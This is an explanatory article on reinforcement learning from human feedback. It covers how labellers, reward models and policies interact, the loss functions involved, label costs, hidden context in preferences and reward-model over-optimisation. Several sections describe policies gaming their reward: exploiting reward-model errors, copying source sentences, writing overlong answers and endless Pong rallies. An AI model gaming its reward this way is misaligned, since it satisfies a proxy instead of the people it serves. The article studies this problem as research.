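# Human labellers and reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: who judges, who is trained, and what happens when the labellers are rewarded too

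## The three stages and what each participant is optimised for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system has just done, and training makes high-reward behaviour more frequent. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most people can read two of them and pick the better one. RLHF builds a reward from these choices. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes them as a proxy for a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) that nobody can write down directly.

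The method became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. The same textbook, online as the RLHF Book, now describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

RLHF has three participants. A labeller, usually a contract worker, judges outputs. A reward model learns to predict those judgements and gives any output a numerical score. The policy, the model the developers want to improve, learns to produce outputs that score well. Training changes the reward model and the policy but not the labeller, whose judgements are taken as given.

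### One prompt, two answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man is going on his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He is nervous and wants advice on what to bring and what to do. Two of the models' summaries of this post can illustrate the whole procedure. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling, his nerves and the request for tips. Summary B mentions the beach, the girl and the request, but omits that this is his first date.

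In the labelling stage, a labeller reads the post and both summaries and chooses the summary that better conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. If the labeller picks A, the resulting preference label records the post, the two summaries and that A is better than B, but not the labeller's reasons. Some labelling interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have reduced even these answers to a binary choice before training. Labellers can also rank several outputs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

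The reward-modelling stage uses the labels to train a reward model. This model starts as a copy of a language model, but the last layer, which would have chosen the next word, is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model on tens of thousands of pairs of summaries until the one the labeller preferred tends to score higher than the other. The trained model can then score any summary of any post, including summaries that no person has read.

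The reinforcement-learning stage takes the reward model, new prompts and a starting policy, normally a language model already trained on human-written examples. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes the wording of high-scoring summaries more probable. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy in small steps. The stage produces an altered policy. No labeller takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels in this stage, after collecting rankings on 33,000 prompts for the reward model.

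### The stages as a loop

Told this way, the stages sound like a production line. In the experiments that brought the method into modern deep learning they ran at the same time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots and Atari game players from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They describe three processes:

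1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person, who says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another to finish. Recorded behaviour goes from the policy to the person, comparisons go from the person to the reward model, and the reward model's updated parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) go to the policy's training. Processes 1 and 3 each update a network, while process 2 adds the person's comparisons to a database.

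In the version of their abstract published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Christiano and colleagues write that the approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". They did this mainly to reduce the cost of human judgement, but the separation also determines what each model learns from. The reward model, which never has to act, learns the goal from human labels. The policy learns how to behave from the reward model's scores and never sees the labels themselves.

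The loop matters because the reward model learns only from behaviour that people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless identical rallies. Language-model developers have collected new labels during training to varying degrees. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, kept collecting labels while training a summarising policy, and refitted the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred this policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time to those of a policy trained using only labels on the original model's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between large batches of labelling and retraining, and Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from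 policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

### From a choice to a loss

A label is a choice and a reward is a number, so the method needs a rule connecting them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers A to B as a function of the gap between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

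$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average.

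The reward model then trains on the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the labeller made. With μ equal to 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if B, and one half for a tie, the loss on one comparison is:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores the first beach summary (A) one point above the second (B). The formula turns this gap into a predicted preference of 73% for A. If the label says A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If it says B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Training follows the slope of the loss, whose size here is the probability the model gave to the summary the labeller rejected. That is 0.27 for a label of A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label of B, which narrows it, so labels the model rated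 less likely change the scores more.

Over many labels these pushes balance. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the model's predicted win probabilities until they match the rates at which people chose each output. If 73 of 100 labellers preferred A, the best gap between the scores of A and B is about 1, and the average loss stays near 0.58 however long training continues.

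### What the policy maximises

The policy's objective uses the finished scores and adds a brake. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* that the policy writes, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the output, π with the subscript "ref" is the probability that the frozen starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the brake. The second term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If training has made summary A ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the policy forfeits 0.23 of its score.

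*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. In one group of tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Part of what the policy learned to preserve therefore came from the starting model rather than from the labels.

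The size of β determines how strongly the trained model favours the higher-scoring answer. In the exact solution to the objective, the odds of A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by *e* raised to the score gap divided by β. If the starting model assigns two summaries equal probability and A scores 1 higher than B, then at β = 1 the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time, which is also how often labellers would prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to one, so the policy almost always writes A, even though labellers would prefer B 27% of the time.

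*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how direct preference optimisation substitutes that exact solution into the reward model's loss, so that developers can fit the policy to the labels without building a separate reward model. This combines the jobs of the reward model and the policy but leaves the labeller's job unchanged.

### Who answers for a disagreement

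The participants and their objectives in the standard design are these:

| Participant | What comes in | What goes out | What training adjusts it to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | A prompt and two or more outputs | A preference label | Nothing inside the algorithm |
| Reward model | Prompts, outputs and preference labels | A score for any output | Predict the labels, by minimising cross-entropy loss |
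| Policy | Prompts, and scores for its own outputs | Outputs | Earn a high score, less the KL penalty |

The labeller is not optimised for anything, so the loss treats her label as a constant. Training can change only the scores, and every mismatch between score and label counts as the reward model's error. Suppose a labeller chose summary B. She may have misread the post, been near the end of her shift, or thought a summary needn't mention that a date is somebody's first. In each case the loss is 1.31, and the correction raises B's score relative to A's by the same amount. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls the source of the labels an "oracle", which fits its role in the mathematics.

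The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on that data predicted the same labellers' choices about 72% of the time. Some of the models' errors must come from disagreement between labellers, which no set of scores can remove.

Christiano and colleagues' 2017 design allowed for labeller error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people go on making mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, which limits how much a single wrong label can affect the reward model. But the 10% is fixed for careful and careless labellers alike, and it gives neither a reason to change.

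### How a labeller can come under a reward

Labellers still have incentives, though these are not part of the algorithm. A labeller is under a reward when something they receive depends on which label they give. A flat hourly wage is not a reward in this sense, because it pays for time and is the same whether the labeller chooses A or B. Three other arrangements do make what the labeller receives depend on the label.

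Pay and scoring are one influence on how labellers answer. Stiennon and colleagues tracked how often each labeller agreed with the researchers and gave labellers regular feedback, and Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose their team of about 40 contractors. Neither check is part of a loss function, but both give labellers who want the work a reason to answer as the person checking would.

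A labeller may also have a stake in the finished model. Chat applications now collect preferences from their users during everyday use, as Lambert describes, and a user who will keep relying on the model may care what it learns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats labels as samples from the preferences of a population. A stake can make those samples inaccurate, because a labeller who wants to steer the model may do better by reporting a preference he does not hold.

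The labeller may itself be a trained model, whose judgements have already been shaped by a loss function. This is now common enough that *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) lists human and language-model annotators side by side as sources of preference labels. In an early case, Ziegler and colleagues tested their method with a stand-in labeller, a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. It always chose the continuation it rated more positive, because its training had rewarded it for predicting the tone of reviews.

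The policy can also change the labels without any change in the labeller's pay, interests or training, because it writes what the labeller reads. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing against copying, and they suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Those labellers earned nothing extra for favouring copied sentences, but the policy received more reward for producing them because the reward model had learned from the labellers' choices.

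## Why human judgement was taken out of the training loop

Before RLHF took its present form, several research groups trained agents on live human judgement. A person watched the agent act, pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and often saw its behaviour change within minutes. This worked well for small tasks. Harder tasks needed more practice than this method could provide, because the agent improved only while somebody was watching.

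### Training by key press

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues taught a simulated prosthetic arm to follow a person's muscle signals. In their actor-critic algorithm, an actor chose the movements and a critic predicted future reward, and the actor learned from whether results were better or worse than predicted. A person saw the arm's target position drawn over its actual position and gave rewards by pressing a key worth +0.5 or −0.5. The algorithm updated every 5 milliseconds, far faster than anybody can react, so the researchers also applied each key press to the updates that followed, with decreasing weight. Training took 300,000 updates, or 25 minutes of recorded muscle signals, and less than ten minutes of the user's time. The arm then held the right angles for most of a test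 on signals from a different day.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, went a step further and removed the critic. In their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the trainer's feedback changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the size of the learning step, *f* for the feedback, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. Feedback of +1 makes the action just taken more probable and −1 makes it less probable. If the trainer does nothing, *f* is zero and the policy doesn't change. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes this as the human replacing the critic. One of the researchers used a games controller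 to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes.

COACH is based on the finding that people judge a learner's action against what they have come to expect of that learner. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The researchers scripted the dogs so that each began its last walk with the same mediocre step. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers who had watched a bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, those who had watched a mediocre dog gave it −18.3, and those who had watched a good one gave it −10.8. COACH can use such feedback because it applies each piece immediately to the policy the trainer is watching. The feedback is hard to store for later use, since praise for a beginner's step would mislead a policy that has since learned a better one.

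The oldest of these systems came closest to RLHF. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an agent that learns a model of its trainer's feedback and takes whichever action the model rates highest. It used a learned substitute for human judgement eight years before the 2017 work on Atari games. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared five or fewer. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

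From then on, most of the agents played at the same level. TAMER always chooses the action its feedback model rates highest, so its play changes only when new feedback changes the model. Programs that practised alone, with the game's score as their reward, learned nothing in their first 500 games, but after several thousand games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

### Nine hundred hours of Atari

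Christiano and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second of game time. COACH changes the policy only when the trainer gives feedback, so a trainer would have to attend the whole run, which would take 23 weeks of full-time work. The computer finished the run in about a day because it played 16 games in parallel and got through some 39 hours of play every hour. Nobody can watch at that rate, so keeping a person in the loop would slow training to the person's speed, and any researcher who wanted to change a setting and start again would need another 23 weeks of somebody's time.

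Christiano and colleagues avoided this by combining a learned model of human judgement, as in TAMER, with ordinary reinforcement learning. People judged a small sample of the behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest. In the Atari experiments, each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons showed people at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps the policy practised on, or about half a percent. Unlike a TAMER agent, the policy also learned to choose actions for the reward they would bring later, so it could keep improving against the reward model when no one was there to judge.

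### How the 2017 agents did

The researchers chose tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the agent, and used it afterwards to measure the result. This let them compare the agent with one trained on the true score in the usual way, and with one trained on the preferences of a synthetic oracle instead of a human labeller. The oracle was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score.

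Human labellers answered 700 queries for each of eight simulated robot tasks, taking an average of 3 to 5 seconds per query. The labellers were contractors, except on two tasks, where one of the researchers did the labelling. Agents trained on these answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as labels generated from the true score to equally efficient. With 1,400 of the generated labels, agents did slightly better than agents given the true score itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which makes the goal easier to find.

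The seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels improved substantially on most of them. But they usually did no better than agents trained on the same number of oracle labels, and often only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer oracle labels. The researchers attributed the shortfall to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and contractors labelling in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a few stretches of play.

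Three tasks departed from this pattern. In Ant, where a four-legged robot has to move to the right, human labels clearly beat the oracle's. Contractors were asked to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the one trained on the true score. Human labels did worse than the true score in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, and the agent trained on them never got past the first level. An agent trained on oracle labels eventually performed nearly as well as one trained in the ordinary way, so the problem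 was how little people could judge from a clip under two seconds long.

Human labels worked better than the score where people knew which early steps lead to success, and worse where the clip didn't show what mattered. The evidence for any single game is weak, though, because each result with human labels comes from one run, while the others are averages over three or five.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

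Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run in a footnote to their paper. The machine cost about $700 a month to rent and training took about a day, so the computing cost about $25. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, because the computing already cost about as much as the labelling.

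They estimated that the reward model had cut the human work by a factor of about a thousand. A thousand times more labelling would have taken 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, and cost $36,000 at the same wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Even showing people every moment of one attempt at one game just once, in pairs of clips, would have taken a million comparisons and about 1,000 hours. That would have cost $7,250, or 290 times the price of the computing.

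### Gains other than money

A labeller only needs to recognise good behaviour, not produce it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time, although none of them could have steered the robot through a backflip or easily written a formula for one. Lambert gives the same reason for using preference labels with language models, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Key-press training shares this advantage, so the argument supports human feedback in general more than it supports keeping the feedback away from the policy.

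Separating human judgement from the agent's training loop changed the kind of judgement people could give. An agent that learns directly from a person needs prompt numerical scores on a consistent scale. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that people find it hard to score consistently, and that a reward model lets them give feedback in whatever form is convenient. Labellers comparing two clips also see both, so they have less need to judge either one against their memory of how the agent used to behave. In the virtual dog experiment, that memory had led people to scold behaviour they would otherwise have praised.

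Labels stored in a database can be reused many times. In the Atari experiments, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps the policy took. A full run therefore involved five million readings of 5,500 labels, so each label was used about 900 times on average. The researchers limited this reuse by keeping only the latest 3,000 labels in use, so that older ones would not outweigh judgements of the agent's new behaviour.

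Developers can also check a stored label before or after a model learns from it. Stiennon and colleagues compared their labellers' choices with their own on a subset of the summaries and found 77% agreement, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They could have discarded a careless labeller's work and retrained the reward model. With COACH, a mistaken key press has already changed the policy by the time anyone notices, and all its later behaviour builds on that change.

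Finally, labelling and training can run at different speeds. The key-press systems had to guess which of many rapid actions a person meant. TAMER spread credit over actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier in one of its tasks, and COACH looked back six steps, about a fifth of a second. When labellers compare recorded clips instead, Kaufmann and colleagues note, feedback can arrive more slowly than the agent acts and need not cover everything it does. The contractors in 2017 signed up for slots on a spreadsheet. The timing of labels still mattered, however. Labels gathered only at the start had produced the endless Pong rallies, so labelling had to continue during training, and when one contractor departed from the usual schedule, progress on one robot task became erratic.

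### From seconds to minutes

Each label took much longer with language models. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, about twelve times as many as an Atari game had needed. They hired labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and they thank 36 contractors by name. The training set took "thousands of labeler hours", and the researchers also spent a good deal of their own time on instructions, questions and checks. If the total was only 2,000 labeller hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, about thirty times as long as comparing a pair of Atari clips.

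The computing had grown as well, with reinforcement learning for the larger model taking around 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Stiennon and colleagues list both costs as limitations, and say the expense kept them from making a comparison with a model trained on an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

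Ouyang and colleagues' team of about 40 labellers produced 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT in 2022. These contained somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each ranking covered. Ranking reduced the reading needed, because a labeller who ranked nine answers supplied as many comparisons as one who read 72 answers in separate pairs.

### What human preferences cost in 2026

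Lambert estimates that developers spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on human preference data. His example of a smaller contract costs around $500,000, almost 14,000 times the labour cost of one Atari run. Suppliers typically deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers can expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the supplier are still settling what the instructions mean. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a finished model.

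These figures are one practitioner's account, and the price per comparison can't be calculated because the number of labels covered by the contract isn't given. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods, and that the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models is unknown. The older label counts may therefore not apply to current systems.

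There is still a case for keeping people out of the inner loop, but now more because of time than money. If a training run produces a million answers and a person needs two minutes to judge each one, the judging takes 33,000 hours. At the US minimum wage, that would cost about $240,000, less than half of Lambert's smaller contract, although skilled labellers would charge more. But a team of 40 would need 21 weeks, delaying training while they worked, and a second run would need another 21. Suppliers cannot easily speed this up, because they plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and ask customers to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks in advance. A reward model can score the same answers without waiting for labellers.

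The 2017 finding that labels had become so cheap that there was little point in using fewer no longer holds. At Lambert's prices, labels are a large expense, and many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Old labels have also turned out to be less reusable than the idea of a permanent database suggests. Labels work best when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer with a new model often has to buy new judgements.

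## What the reward model does to the labels

Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two answers, and 70 prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model turns these choices into scores for the policy, which changes how much the 30 dissenting labels count.

### Seventy votes out of a hundred

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the score gap that fits these labels best is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The exact solution to the policy's objective, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use in their experiments, turns this gap into odds. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy's odds are:

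$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{\log(70/30)/\beta} = \left(\frac{70}{30}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, the policy writes A 70% of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, the odds are the labellers' odds raised to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to one, so the policy writes A about 99.98% of the time, even though 30 people preferred B. With β still at 0.1, a 51–49 split gives A 60% of the time, a 55–45 split gives it 88%, and a 60–40 split gives it 98%.

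Real training may stop short of this optimum, and a real starting model rarely gives two answers equal probability. But whenever β is below 1, the policy is still more one-sided than the labellers who trained it.

### Disagreement without a recorded cause

Whether 99.98% is a good result depends on why 30 people chose B, which the labels don't record. If they misread the answers, the policy should write A every time, but if they were beginners who needed a simpler explanation, it should sometimes write B.

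*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, which is anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed and any momentary error. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but may prevent the others from attending college.

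Suppose 80 of 100 customers have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of convenience when the grant is mentioned, while the other 20 each gain the equivalent of 10 units. Mentioning the grant then benefits customers by 1.2 units on average. But 80 of the 100 labels are against mentioning it, and at β = 0.1 a policy that starts out equally likely to mention or omit the grant ends up omitting it by odds of about a million to one.

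With more than two possible answers, even a majority can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they win, on average, against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. Suppose 60 labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A:

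| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Sixty people out of 100 prefer A to B, yet B gets the higher score because it always beats C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B about 0.3 above A, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy produces B 21 times as often as A. Without the comparisons with C, A would have won easily. Which outputs labellers are shown therefore affects the result even when every labeller answers honestly. Borda count also gives labellers a reason to answer dishonestly, as voting theorists have long known.

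Borda count is sometimes a reasonable way to combine opinions. In the table, B is nobody's last choice, while 40 people put A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the reward model ranks outputs by their average value to people, as most developers would hope. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but would also limit the influence of a few fanatics.

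Collecting more labels cannot settle which case applies. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A label records which answer a student preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to her.

They tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. Labellers chose the more helpful answer in about half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model isn't told which instruction applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one:

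| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model's scores are a compromise between two instructions that conflict on these prompts. To address this, the researchers trained reward models that give each output a range of possible scores, which is wide where labels conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom of that range, the best of these models ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time. Its agreement with the helpfulness labels was 66.2%, two percentage points below the standard model's. They tested only the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

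### Labels that the reward model overrides

Pooling labels works best when the mistakes are random. If labellers sometimes press the wrong button, their errors go in both directions and largely cancel out. Aouad and colleagues generated 300,000 labels from a large reward model and added random noise that changed 33.6% of them. Smaller reward models trained on the noisy labels still improved with more data, in much the same pattern as those trained on the clean labels.

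In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. In the example of 100 labellers, this assumption treats ten votes as coin tosses, five for each answer, and leaves a real vote of 65 to 25. The best score gap rises from 0.85 to 0.96. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds of writing A rise from about 4,800:1 to about 14,000:1. This correction is useful if the 30 dissenters made mistakes, but it discards five of their votes if they meant what they chose.

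The 2017 system also kept the reward model from memorising individual labels. It trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. It held back about 37% of the data from each model for validation, and penalised large parameters enough to keep the error on the held-back data somewhat above the error on the training data. A label that conflicts with many similar ones has little effect on a model trained this way.

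*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often reward models contradict labellers, using 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. It tested two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The first had trained on three other datasets, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF. The first model gave the higher score to the answer the labeller had chosen in 57% of pairs, and the second did so in 74%. The second model therefore still disagreed with 26% of the labels, or about 42,000, after training on them. In 8% of all pairs, the first model agreed with the labeller and the second did not, so training had made the scores for those pairs worse by this measure.

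To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, mark each answer for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness on 73% of pairs. Where it did find a difference, it agreed with the labeller on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. Some of the overridden labels may therefore be errors, or choices between answers that hardly differ. Because the labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, 74% may be close to the most that any reward model should achieve. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias that the labellers lack, and Revel and colleagues warn that some of the feature marks changed when they used a different language model.

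In another test, the researchers had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. If the chosen answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would reverse its preference rose by 13%. The effect is small, but a policy in training can repeat any wording that raises its score.

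### Outputs nobody judged

During training, the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, and so may move away from the outputs that people judged.

Christiano and colleagues showed the danger in Pong, where collecting labels only at the start of training led to endless rallies. A program generated the labels from the game's true score, so they contained no human mistakes. But they covered only the play of an untrained agent, which presumably loses many points and seldom wins one. The reward model therefore captured only part of the true reward. More careful labellers could not have prevented this, because no early clip showed a rally that went on too long.

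In their normal design, labelling continued throughout training but slowed down. When the agent had practised for twice as long, labellers were answering questions at about half the rate. To choose the questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed labellers the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. This directed labels to behaviour the reward models had not yet learned to judge, although on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

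In language models, the same problem appears as over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising after the real quality of the outputs has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring quality with people would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

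The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. The constant *a* reflects the early gains, and *b* the rate at which the smaller reward model becomes misleading. The curve peaks where *d* equals *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). The researchers also tried best-of-*n* sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of *n* answers from a fixed policy. The curve for this method was *d*(*a* − *bd*). They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held at 60,000.

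Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the policy could move further before quality fell. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, but at any given distance the policy was no better than one trained without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

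They offer two explanations for the curve. The first is noise. If a reward model's score is real quality plus an equally variable random error, choosing the highest-scoring answers selects for both, and only half the apparent improvement is real. Noise alone would not make quality fall, and they attribute the fall to extrapolation. If longer answers are always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any the labellers saw. The researchers had observed this with InstructGPT-style models, which wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

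Fresh labels correct this kind of error because they cover the policy's new behaviour. Once labellers compare one of the overlong answers with a shorter one, the next reward model is trained on evidence that an answer can be too long. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide training into *k* equal stages and fit a new reward model before each, the final gold score rises by *bd* log *k*. Taken literally, two stages would double the best achievable quality and ten would multiply it by ten. The researchers did not test this prediction and say it must fail beyond some number of stages. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the last.

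In the newest measurements, adding more labels without new rounds brought diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score it could achieve by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew roughly with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log *M* by only 40%. In one set of runs, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%.

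The reason is that finding a better answer resembles drawing numbers from a bell curve and keeping the highest. Each further improvement requires many times more draws, and the labels have to be good enough to identify the best one. The theory also implies that developers should let the policy's KL divergence from its starting model grow only in proportion to log *M*, so doubling the labels justifies only a small, fixed increase.

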